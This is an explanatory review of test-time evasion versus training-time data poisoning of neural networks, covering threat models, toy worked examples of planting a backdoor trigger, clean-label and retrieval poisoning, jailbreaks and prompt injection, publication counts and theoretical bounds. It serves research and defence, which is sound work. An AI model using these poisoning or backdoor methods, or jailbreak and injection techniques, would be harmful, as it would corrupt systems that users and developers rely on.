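# Test-time and training-time attacks on neural networks, and why test-time evasion has been studied more

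## What the two kinds of attack are

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Much of it concerns neural networks, the learning systems behind modern image recognition and chatbots. In a test-time attack, also called an inference-time attack, the attacker gives a finished network inputs designed to make it err, without changing the network itself. The main form is evasion. In a training-time attack, usually data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the material the network learns from, so that the finished network already contains a fault.

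Researchers have worked much more on evasion than on poisoning. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg observed in *BadNets* (2017) that security research on deep learning had dealt mainly with altered inputs. The apparent size of the imbalance depends partly on how the two kinds of attack are defined, because several familiar attacks are close to the boundary between them.

### Training, inference and the threat model

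A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "stop sign". The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine which output each input gets. Training is the search for good values of $\theta$. The developers gather a dataset $D$ of pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ is the right answer for $x$. They also choose a loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from $y$. An algorithm then adjusts $\theta$ to make the total loss over the dataset small:

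$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

The notation "arg min" means the value of $\theta$ at which the sum is smallest. Nobody can find that value exactly for a neural network, so developers settle for parameters with a low loss.

Inference is the use of the trained model on new inputs. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes the parameters as fixed during inference, when the model only computes outputs. It also points out that training and using a model this way assumes that the inputs at inference come from the same distribution as the training data. Most attacks break this assumption. Evasion does so by changing the inputs at inference, and poisoning does so by changing the training data.

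Whether a model is secure depends on who is attacking it, so researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, divide knowledge into four items: the training data, the way the system represents its inputs, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four works in a white-box setting. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, though even this attacker knows something about the training data, since an animal classifier must have learned from pictures of animals. Black-box attackers often train a substitute model on similar data, attack it, and hope the attack also works on the target. In poisoning, it also matters whether the attacker knows in advance the exact inputs on which the model is to fail, because some poisoning attacks work only on those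 inputs. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, found that earlier work had left this unstated. An attack is adaptive if the attacker knows what defence is in place and designs around it.

In evasion, the attacker's capability is how far, and in what ways, they may alter an input. Someone disguising a malicious PDF file, for example, can add content but cannot remove the parts that do the damage. In poisoning, capability is mostly the poisoning budget, which is the share or number of training examples the attacker controls, together with whether the attacker can choose their labels. Attacks are usually divided by goal into those on integrity (particular bad inputs get through while the system otherwise works), availability (the system becomes useless to its legitimate users) and privacy (the attacker learns something secret about the model or its data).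 Privacy attacks, such as copying a model by querying it, can also take place at test time, but they are not evasion because they do not make the model err.

### The two attacks as optimisation problems

The evader has an input $x$ with right answer $y$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

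Here $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change, for example the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size allowed. The parameters $\theta$ stay fixed. If the model gets $x+\delta$ wrong, that altered input is an adversarial example. A white-box attacker can search for one with the same calculus that trained the network. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas the attacker calculates how the loss changes with $x$ and adjusts $x$ to raise it. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead lowers the loss measured against that answer.

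*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) formulates the problem differently, as a search for the smallest change that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer while keeping every pixel in its legal range. Biggio and Roli object that this measures a model's sensitivity but reveals little about its security, because an attacker who can make larger changes has no reason to stop at the smallest one that works. An input that barely crosses the boundary between two classes fails once the defender shifts that boundary slightly. The objection seems right for attackers like malware writers, who care much more about evading detection than about keeping the change small.

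The poisoner chooses a set $P$ of examples to put into the training data:

$$\max_{P\in\Phi} A(\theta^*(P)) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P} L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

$D$ is again the clean data, and $D\cup P$ is the full training set, including the poison set $P$. $\Phi$ is the collection of poison sets that the attacker's capability allows. $\theta^*(P)$ is the parameters that training on $D\cup P$ produces, and $A$ is the attacker's objective, which is high when a model with those parameters behaves as the attacker wants.

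This is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. The attacker controls $P$ but can influence $\theta^*$ only through training, so evaluating a candidate $P$ exactly requires training a model on it. An evader already has a trained model and can check a candidate $\delta$ by running the model once. Attackers can approximate the inner problem, but Biggio and Roli still describe gradient-based poisoning as much more computationally demanding than evasion.

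### A worked example

Suppose a model sorts numbers into two classes, A and B. The training data are 0, 1 and 2 for class A, and 8, 9 and 10 for class B. Training takes the mean of each class, 1 and 9, and stores their midpoint, 5, as a threshold, which is the model's only parameter. At inference the model labels anything below 5 as A and anything above 5 as B.

An evader has the input 8 and wants the model to output A. Subtracting 3.1 gives 4.9, which is below the threshold, so the model outputs A. The attack doesn't move the threshold, so anyone else who sends 8 still gets B. If the evader could change an input by at most 2, no attack on 8 would work, because the lowest number they could reach is 6, which is still above the threshold. A proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction is called a certificate.

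A poisoner adds one training point, 29, with the label A. The mean of class A becomes (0 + 1 + 2 + 29) / 4 = 8, the mean of class B is still 9, and the threshold moves from 5 to 8.5. The classifier now labels an unmodified 8 as A, along with every other number between 5 and 8.5, no matter who submits it.

How far a poisoned point moves the threshold depends on how much clean data there is. If class A had contained 300 clean points with a mean of 1, the same poison at 29 would have moved the threshold only to about 5.05, while the evader's step from 8 to 4.9 would have worked exactly as before. The clean data dilutes the poison here because the classifier uses averages. A neural network does not average its training data, so whether more clean data weakens poison there has to be tested by experiment. The point at 29 is also easy to spot because it lies far from the rest of class A, which would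 be a problem for a real poisoner.

### Indiscriminate poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning into three forms according to what the attacker wants from the finished model. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to do badly in general, so the objective $A$ is the model's loss on clean inputs. In the example, moving the poison from 29 to 42 puts the threshold at 10.125, and the model then misclassifies all three members of class B. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants wrong answers on particular inputs and prefers to leave the others alone. The poison at 29 does roughly this, since 8 changes class while 9 and 10 keep theirs. Here $A$ is the negative of the loss on the chosen inputs, computed with the labels the attacker wants them to get. The obvious weakness of indiscriminate poisoning, which Gu and colleagues raise against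 an earlier attack, is that developers test a model on held-out data before using it, and a model that does badly in general will fail the test.

A backdoor avoids this. It is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or phrase the attacker chooses. Gu and colleagues require the backdoored model to reach the accuracy its user expects on clean validation data, and to give different outputs from an honestly trained model on inputs with the trigger. In one of their demonstrations, a traffic-sign recogniser read a stop sign correctly until someone attached a yellow Post-it note.

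The one-number example can include a trigger if every input gets a second number, which is 0 in all the clean data. The model assigns an input to whichever class has the nearer mean. With clean training data, the second number makes no difference, and the boundary stays at 5. The attacker then adds one training point, (9, 12), labeled A. The mean of A moves to (3, 3), and the mean of B stays at (9, 0). For inputs whose second number is 0, the boundary moves only to 5.25. The model still classifies all six original points correctly, so a test on clean data doesn't reveal the attack. But a second number of 12 now acts as a trigger that makes the model classify (8, 12), (9, 12) and (10, 12) as A.

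A backdoor thus requires the attacker to act at both stages, and at test time it can look like evasion, since both can involve a sticker on a stop sign. Backdoors count as training-time attacks because the attacker can choose any pattern and make the network learn to respond to it, whereas an evader has to find a pattern that a normally trained network already misreads. In the example, adding a 12 has no effect on the clean model.

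In the backdoor example, the poisoned point looks like a member of class B with the wrong label, so a careful person checking the data might remove it. Clean-label poisoning is designed to get past such checks. Every altered example has a label that a human would call correct, and the damage comes from subtler changes to the input. The term refers only to how the poisoning is hidden, so a clean-label attack can be targeted, indiscriminate or a backdoor.

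### Borderline cases

An intruder who can edit the stored parameters does not need poisoned data. Gu and colleagues include this case, since their attacker is a company that a customer has hired to train the model, and it may add bad examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or set the parameters by hand. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) contrasts such an insider with a weaker attacker who can only add a few examples to the training set. Editing finished weights fits much better with training-time attacks than with evasion, even though it does not interfere with learning, because it leaves the victim with different parameters from those honest training would have produced and affects every later input. Biggio and Roli also classify it as a training-time attack. It is not data poisoning, so a defence that inspects the training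 data would miss it.

Systems that keep learning from their users are another case where the distinction is unclear, because an input sent at test time soon becomes a training example. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, tested this on a spam filter that retrained itself on every message it received, using its own classifications as labels. The attack messages each contained one nonsense word, and the filter correctly marked them as spam. As they accumulated, they reduced the statistical weight of the words that real spam uses. It took 341,700 attack messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through, a rate that Graham-Cumming called impractical.

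*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calculates how many points an attacker needs for a similar attack on a simple intrusion detector. The detector accepts a data point as normal if it lies within a fixed radius of the mean of the points accepted so far, and then includes the new point in the mean. An attacker who keeps submitting points at the edge of the accepted region can move the region until it covers a point the detector should have rejected. If the detector started with $N$ clean points and the attacker supplies all the new ones, moving the centre by $d$ radii takes at least $N(e^d - 1)$ points. With 100 clean points, that is about 172 submissions for one radius and 639 for two.

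In both attacks, each submission is an ordinary input when it arrives and does harm only through the retraining. An attack that would fail if the developers froze the parameters is a training-time attack. By this test, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting offensive messages within a day of its release on Twitter, was poisoned, at least if it learned the offensive language from its users, as Cinà and colleagues and others report.

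Many language-model applications search a collection of documents for each question and add what they find to the model's input. An attacker can change the answers by planting false or malicious text in that collection. People often call this poisoning, and the data is indeed poisoned. But it is a test-time attack delivered through a third party, because the model's parameters never change. Deleting the planted document restores the model's earlier behavior. If a developer later gathers the same document into a training set, the attack can become data poisoning as well.

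Jailbreaks and prompt injection also act at test time. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else, such as a web page or an e-mail, in the hope that the model will follow them. Both fit the evasion problem because the attacker controls only the input, but the bound on $\delta$ has to be read more loosely. A jailbreaker does not have to keep the prompt close to a harmless original, and the input is limited only by what the system lets a user or a web page put in front of the model.

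### Where the distinction came from

The earliest work dealt with spam. By 2004, most widely used spam filters included a classifier that learned from its owner's mail, usually by estimating how strongly each word indicated spam. Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words. Biggio and Roli date the start of the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message could defeat such filters. That year, Graham-Cumming also presented two attacks of this kind on a filter called POPFile. The first added random words and got only 0.04% of the messages through. The second sent 10,000 messages to one user, each with a hidden remote image that revealed whether the message had arrived, and trained another filter on the results to find which words worked. The second attack succeeded, but blocking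 remote images was enough to prevent it.

The trade name for this padding was "Bayes poison", after the statistical method in the filters, but it only evaded them. Actual poisoning appeared in the same year. *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) used a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, and added about a hundred common English words to each spam message. A filter trained on the result learned to treat everyday vocabulary as a sign of spam. It still caught every spam message, but it also marked more of the legitimate messages as spam, even though they had not been altered. Of the messages it marked as spam, the share that really were spam fell from 85% to 67%. Stern and colleagues doubted that spammers would use the attack. All the biggest senders would need to cooperate, and any one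 of them could do better by dropping out, since poisoned filters let less spam through.

In February 2006 Graham-Cumming sorted the known attacks into those that get spam delivered and those that make the filter reject good mail. This division by effect does not match the division by stage, since the one-word messages get spam delivered by corrupting what the filter has learned. A month later Barreno and colleagues separated effect from stage by classifying attacks on three independent axes: whether an attack influences training, whether it aims at particular inputs or at any, and whether it violates integrity or availability. They called attacks that influence training "causative" and the rest "exploratory". The later terms "poisoning" and "evasion" largely replaced these, although "exploratory" also covered probing a system for information, which "evasion" does not.

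For some years after that, researchers studied poisoning at least as actively as evasion. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used gradients to design poisoned training points for the support vector machine, a standard classifier before neural networks became dominant. They attacked classifiers trained on 100 examples to tell two handwritten digits apart. In the runs they showed, adding a single poisoned point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

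A year later, an overlapping group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, introduced gradient-based evasion in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector of malicious PDF files with a nonlinear decision rule, and the most aggressive evasion they could think of succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity itself protected the detector. But Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient of the decision function instead of guessing which changes would work, and showed that support vector machines and small neural networks were easy to evade.

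Szegedy and colleagues arrived at much the same method in the same year, but they were trying to understand what deep networks learn from images, not studying attackers. They found that changes too small to see could turn a correct label into nearly any other. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately on different data. They coined the term "adversarial example", and their result drew far more computer-vision researchers to the subject than the earlier security work had. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that many newcomers mistook this for the beginning of the field.

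Deep learning had no comparable poisoning result until August 2017, when Gu and colleagues published the first neural-network backdoors. Their attacker ran the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, which appeared that December, described an attacker who had no access to the learning system and could only add a few examples to its training set.

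## Publication counts and the reasons researchers give for the imbalance

Nobody seems to have used one method to count publications on both kinds of attack across the whole literature. Any estimate of the imbalance therefore combines lists that different people compiled for different purposes. These lists leave little doubt that evasion has been studied more, but they don't allow a reliable estimate of how much more.

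### Counting evasion papers

Security researcher Nicholas Carlini compiled the longest list, which aims to include every adversarial-example paper on arXiv, the website where many machine-learning researchers post their work. A reading guide that Carlini (2018) last revised in November 2019 describes the full list as having more than 1,000 papers. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, so it grew by roughly 180 papers a month between those dates.

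A research group then announced an automatic continuation in Waseda University's *New pages*. By 1 September 2026, Waseda University had added 2,806 papers, 226 of them from August. The two lists together contain about 16,500 papers.

The continuation also counts papers that are not about evasion. The group trained a simple word-frequency classifier on Carlini's list, and the page shows every new paper that scores at least 40%. In testing, a paper from the list outscored a paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. That is easy to achieve if most outside papers are on unrelated topics, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles papers on closely related ones. At least nine of the August titles mention backdoors, and one of those papers scored 96%. At least five more use "poisoning" for planting documents in a search collection, which is a test-time attack, and at least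 thirteen mention jailbreaks or prompt injection. Either Carlini's list already contained papers like these, or their vocabulary is too close to that of evasion papers for the classifier to separate them.

### Counting poisoning papers

There is no list of poisoning papers of this size. A volunteer's collection, *Awesome Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, only goes up to a 2024 conference because its maintainer had moved on to other subjects. The remaining counts come from surveys and keyword searches.

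Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, searched Google Scholar year by year. For 2021, a search of titles and abstracts for "poison attack machine learning" found 22 papers, and one for "poisoning attack supervised learning" found 12. The second search returned 6,511 results when Qiu ran it on full records. That number is not a usable count of poisoning research, since the same search returned 3,789 results for 2013, when neither narrow search found anything. But the narrow searches miss a lot, since Qiu infers from them that work on the subject began only in 2014, six years after Nelson and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes.

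Surveys from about the same time give roughly similar totals. Cinà and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers from 15 years, and classified about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences in computer vision. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers more than 80 papers. These totals include only the papers the surveyors selected, so the field is at least this large.

The best recent count covers only defences against backdoors. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, went through nine leading security and AI conferences from 2018 to 2025 and found 181 papers. They added two well-known defences from elsewhere and warn that the true total is much higher. The table shows their yearly figures beside those from Qiu's two narrow searches.

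| Year | "Poison attack machine learning" | "Poisoning attack supervised learning" | Backdoor defences at nine conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 1 | not covered |
| 2018 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2020 | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| 2021 | 22 | 12 | 15 |
| 2022 | not covered | not covered | 24 |
| 2023 | not covered | not covered | 51 |
| 2024 | not covered | not covered | 48 |
| 2025 | not covered | not covered | 36 (one conference missing) |

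The ratio of 13,697 to 181, about 76 to 1, means very little. Carlini's list includes attacks and defences from anyone who posts a paper, whereas the 181 are peer-reviewed defences against one form of poisoning, published at nine selective venues.

A comparison within a single search would be fairer, and *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects adversarial robustness, incidentally provides one. While screening its search results, the survey excluded 44.2% of papers because they dealt with evasion but not with data, and 2.7% because they dealt with poisoning, a ratio of about 16 to 1. This ratio is probably also too high, because "adversarial robustness" is mainly a term of evasion research.

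Terminology skews other searches too. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) acknowledges that adversarial attacks include poisoning, but uses the phrase for evasion alone "for simplicity". A search for "adversarial attack" will therefore find evasion papers that use the phrase this way and miss backdoor papers that never use it.

Many poisoning papers may also be missing from every list. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *adversarial machine learning* page lists 8,984 English-language articles from organisations in China between 2019 and 2024, or 27% of the world total. That implies a world total of about 33,000 articles in six years, more than twice as many as on Carlini's list. The figures are not split by type of attack, so the share about training-time attacks is unknown.

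### Whether the gap has narrowed

In relative terms, the gap probably narrowed between 2019 and 2025. Carlini's list grew at most fourteenfold, while the cumulative number of backdoor defences at the nine conferences grew about 45-fold, from 4 to 181. A small starting count makes such a large ratio easier to reach, though, and the absolute gap widened by thousands of papers.

Most of that catching up happened before language models became the main target. The number of papers on backdoor defences rose steeply until 2023 and then levelled off. The 2025 count lacks NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had not yet taken place, but the counts still level off when NeurIPS is excluded from every year, with 34 papers in 2023, 36 in 2024 and 36 in 2025.

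No yearly count seems to compare papers on poisoning with papers on jailbreaks for language models alone. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) still called poisoning an emerging area and believed theirs was the first review devoted to it. Their method would suit such a count. They required each paper's title or abstract to contain a word for poisoning, one for language models and one for training, then excluded jailbreaks and other test-time attacks by hand.

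The answer also depends on whether jailbreaks count as evasion. Under the definition used here, they do, so the many papers on jailbreaking belong on the test-time side and may well have widened the gap again. A count limited to papers on small changes to images would exclude them.

Counts based on surveys are also less reliable for recent years, because surveys take time to write and publish and so cite few of the newest papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited by 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The surplus of attacks appears to shrink after 2022, which Zhang attributes to this citation lag. The same lag would hide any recent surge in poisoning research.

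### Reasons that concern training

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) wrote in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that most recent work on machine-learning security had dealt with test-time attacks and that poisoning was "less well-studied". In the same sentence they called poisoning harder both to carry out and to defend against, and gave a reason for each. They did not say outright that the difficulty caused the neglect, though readers will naturally infer it.

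Their reason on the attacker's side is that a poisoning attack depends on the entire training set, while a test-time attack depends only on the learned parameters. In the one-number example, the effect of the poisoned point depended on how much clean data surrounded it. Neural networks add another uncertainty because, as Koh and colleagues point out, a poisoning attack may work on a network trained with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) and fail on one trained with another.

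This reason would be stronger if experiments showed that poison stops working after small changes to the data, the network or the seed, and weaker if poison worked even when the attacker knew none of these. Koh and colleagues themselves describe backdoor attacks that required no knowledge of the model and, in one case, no knowledge of the training set either, so the reason may apply mainly to indiscriminate poisoning.

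On the defender's side, Koh and colleagues say that adversarial training has no analogue against poisoning. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

At each step the defender attacks the current model, which takes a few gradient calculations, and then adjusts $\theta$ to get the altered inputs right. Against poisoning, the defender has to choose a whole learning procedure $T$, which turns a dataset into parameters:

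$$\min_{T}\ \max_{P\in\Phi}\ A\big(T(D\cup P)\big)$$

Here $P$, $\Phi$ and $A$ are the poison set, the sets the attacker may choose from and the attacker's objective, as before. Testing one $P$ against one $T$ now takes a full training run, and finding the worst $P$ takes many. A successful simulated attack at test time also gives the defender an adversarial example that, with its correct label, is useful training data, whereas the obvious response to a known poisoned example is to delete it, which may not help against the next one.

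A method of training on simulated poison that withstood adaptive attacks would refute the claim, while repeated failures to build one would support it. Neither result would show that the lack of such a defence kept researchers away, since an unsolved problem can also attract them. Evidence of that effect would be a rise in evasion papers after adversarial training spread, consisting largely of attempts to improve or break it.

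Training also adds to the computation that experiments require. Cinà and colleagues explain why solving the bilevel problem with gradients takes so much computation. The standard calculation inverts a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, so memory grows with the square of the number of parameters and computing time with the cube. For a network with ten million parameters, the matrix has $10^{14}$ entries and would take up about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Shortcuts avoid storing the matrix, but Cinà and colleagues still consider the approach too demanding for modern deep networks. An evader needs only the gradient with respect to one input, which takes about as much computation as a single training step on that input.

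Cinà and colleagues present this as an obstacle to better poisoning attacks, but do not claim that it pushed researchers towards evasion. If it did, poisoning researchers should mostly use small models and datasets. Abad and colleagues report that over 73% of backdoor defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers might also use small datasets out of habit, so a better test would compare what evasion researchers with similar budgets use. The argument that heavy computation deters poisoning research would be weaker if effective poisoning did not need the bilevel calculation. Stamping a trigger on some images and changing their labels takes little computation, and Koh and colleagues reached the same error rate in 27 seconds with a faster approximation as in 286 minutes with their gradient-based attack. However,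 even a poison that is easy to compute is expensive to test on a large language model, because the test requires a training run.

### Reasons that concern how research spreads

Koh and colleagues trace the wave of evasion research to a "striking discovery", the invisible image changes that Szegedy and colleagues reported. Zhang argues more generally that a surprising vulnerability in a trusted system is easier to present, and easier for reviewers to judge, than a gradual improvement in security. But Zhang is comparing attacks with defences, and poisoning can also produce surprising vulnerabilities, such as a backdoored stop-sign reader. The argument would explain the imbalance between evasion and poisoning only if evasion demonstrations were more striking or easier for others to repeat. Zhang also observes that each new model or interface gives researchers something new to attack. This fits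 the imbalance better, because anyone with access can try a test-time attack the same day, while a poisoning experiment requires training.

Researchers could use citation records to test whether the early image demonstrations drew people to study evasion. If they did, later evasion papers should cite those demonstrations as their starting point, and newcomers should come more from computer vision than from security. An equally vivid poisoning result that led to no comparable increase in research would count against this explanation.

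Shared benchmarks are another possible cause, because they let researchers show progress by beating a published number. Zhang links the rapid growth of attack papers between 2017 and 2022 to benchmark datasets and more standard threat models, among other things, but does not separate evasion from poisoning. Researchers who study training-time attacks often complain about the lack of common standards. Abad and colleagues found that differences in attacks, datasets and assumptions make it nearly impossible to compare backdoor defences fairly. Fendley and colleagues found few standard measures in work on language models. For example, one paper used "stealthiness" to mean that poison is hard to detect, while another used it to mean a small poisoning budget.

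Timing is the most important evidence on whether benchmarks explain the imbalance. A jump in poisoning papers after the release of a good poisoning benchmark would support the explanation. If evasion research was already growing quickly before it had benchmarks, they are more likely to be a result of its popularity. The explanation would also have to account for the rise in backdoor defences from 3 in 2020 to 51 in 2023, which happened without agreed standards.

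*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests a simpler factor. It notes that research on adversarial examples in deep learning began a few years before research on backdoors, also called trojans, and has a more mature literature. If this head start is the whole explanation, backdoor research should follow the same growth curve about four years later. The head start exists only within deep learning, since researchers were already studying the poisoning of spam filters in the 2000s.

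### Access to inputs and to training data

The remaining explanation is that more attackers can reach a model's inputs than its training data, so researchers study the more likely threat. The nearest published argument comes from Cinà and colleagues, who call several poisoning threat models unrealistic. Some indiscriminate attacks on deep networks assume that the attacker controls almost the whole training set. Some targeted attacks assume that the attacker knows exactly what input the model will later see, which is impossible if a camera takes the picture in unpredictable light. But Cinà and colleagues regard poisoning a small share of the data as realistic. Koh and colleagues go further, writing that tampering with the data of systems that learn from their users could be "as easy as creating a new user account".

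The explanation depends on how many people could plant training data in real systems and how much they would need to plant, which are both questions of fact. It is stronger if developers control their data sources closely or if attacks need a large share of the data, and weaker if models learn from material that anyone can edit and a small number of examples is enough. Records of actual attacks are also relevant, but successful backdoors may be missing from them because they are designed to go unnoticed.

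## Theory: limits on attack and defence in each setting

When Koh and colleagues called poisoning harder to defend against than evasion, they were comparing the defences that existed in 2018. Theorems can address how well any defence could do, including future ones. Impossibility results show that some attack succeeds whatever the defender does, while certificates give guarantees for a particular defence. Most results of either kind concern simplified learners, so their assumptions matter as much as their bounds.

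### Concentration of measure

Suppose a classifier's input is a record of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the classifier errs only on the 1% of records with the most heads, those with about 5,116 or more. A typical record has about 5,000 heads, so an attacker can cause an error by changing 116 tails to heads. Although errors are rare, 232 changes, or 2.3% of the input, are enough to cause one for 99% of all records.

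A space has concentration of measure if, for every region that holds at least half of the probability, almost all points lie within a short distance of it. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, derived both evasion and poisoning attacks from this property.

For evasion, let $E$ be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let $\varepsilon$ be its probability. If less than half of all inputs lay within a distance $b_1$ of $E$, the remaining inputs would hold more than half of the probability. By concentration, all but a share smaller than $\varepsilon$ of the space would then lie within $b_1$ of those remaining inputs, including some members of $E$. This is a contradiction, because the remaining inputs are by definition farther than $b_1$ from $E$. So at least half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of an error. Applying concentration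 again to that half shows that almost all inputs lie within $b_1 + b_2$ of an error, for some further distance $b_2$. The argument does not depend on how the classifier works or on the shape of $E$.

If an input consists of $n$ independent coordinates, the number of coordinates an attacker must change to raise the error rate from $\varepsilon$ to $1-\gamma$ is at most

$$b = \sqrt{n \,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}}$$

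With $n$ = 10,000 and both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ at 1%, the formula gives about 300 changes. That is more than the 232 in the coin example because the formula covers every possible error region.

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same formula to poisoning by treating a whole training set of $m$ examples as one point with $m$ coordinates. The "error region" is the collection of training sets that produce a model that fails on a chosen test input, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that an honestly drawn training set belongs to it. With $m$ in place of $n$, an attacker who replaces about 300 of 10,000 examples, or about 3,000 of a million, can raise the chance of failure from 1% to 99%. Every replacement is correctly labelled, so this is clean-label poisoning. The attacker can also target any other bad property of the trained model, such as a high overall error rate.

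The formula is the same in both settings, but the assumptions differ. The evasion result requires inputs to come from a concentrated distribution. Mathematicians have proved concentration for Gaussian data, for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, and for data with independent coordinates, but the pixels of a photograph are far from independent. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) later estimated the concentration of standard image collections and found too little to account for the errors of existing classifiers. Real evasion attacks on images therefore probably succeed more because of how networks learn than because of concentration.

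The poisoning result relies on much weaker assumptions about the data. The space of training sets is automatically concentrated if the training examples are drawn independently, a standard assumption in learning theory. However, the result assumes a much stronger attacker, who must read the entire training set before choosing what to replace. The learner must also be deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same model. The proof shows that a harmful training set exists nearby but does not give a fast way to find it.

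Unlike an evader, who always knows the input they are altering, a poisoner rarely knows all the data they are adding to. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that make LASSO, a regression method meant to keep only the most relevant input variables, keep the wrong ones. They proved that, in this setting, an attacker who knows only the distribution of the data is weaker than one who has seen the actual sample. In some of their experiments, even seeing 20% of the sample hardly helped. The 3,000-in-a-million figure therefore probably overstates what a stranger who edits a few web pages can do.

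### How much harm a given share of poison can do

An older result limits what a defender can promise against indiscriminate poisoning. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li let the attacker replace each training example with probability $\beta$ by anything at all. Their bound follows from a case with only two inputs, $u$ and $v$, where $v$ turns up with probability $\varepsilon$. The learner is choosing between two rules that agree about $u$ and disagree about $v$. At every opportunity, the attacker inserts $v$ with the wrong label. Correctly labelled copies of $v$ then make up a share $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$ of the data, and wrongly labelled copies make up $\beta$. When

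$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

the two shares are equal, and the data looks the same whichever rule is true. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of $\varepsilon$.

Solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\beta/(1-\beta)$, even with unlimited data and computing time. With 1% poison the limit is 1.01%, and with 10% it is 11.1%. These error rates are small compared with the near-total failure that concentration predicts for evasion. But they are lower bounds, and actual algorithms can do far worse, as the poisoning of SpamBayes showed.

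A poisoner who knows which input the model will face can do more damage. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where at least one of the rules the learner chooses from is perfectly accurate. If the attacker can change a share $\eta$ of the training data after seeing both the data and the test input, the lowest error rate the learner can achieve is on the order of $d\eta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the set of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination.

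Hanneke and colleagues showed that when no rule is perfect, an attacker can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%. For example, suppose the training data is 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the learner predicts one further toss by taking the majority. Without poisoning, it is right half the time. The gap between heads and tails is typically around 100 and rarely above 200. An attacker who knows the result of the further toss and can change 100 of the training tosses can shift the gap by 200 in favour of the wrong answer, which makes the prediction wrong about 97% of the time.

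Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, determined how well a randomised learner can do. In the coin example, such a learner picks 100 tosses at random and takes their majority. On average only one of the 100 is poisoned, and one toss changes the majority only when the count is nearly even. The extra error falls from almost 50 percentage points to the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, or 10 points. For a general set of rules, the lowest achievable extra error, compared with the most accurate rule, is on the order of $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee can be made to hold even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers before choosing the poison, because the attacker cannot choose the data distribution to suit those numbers.

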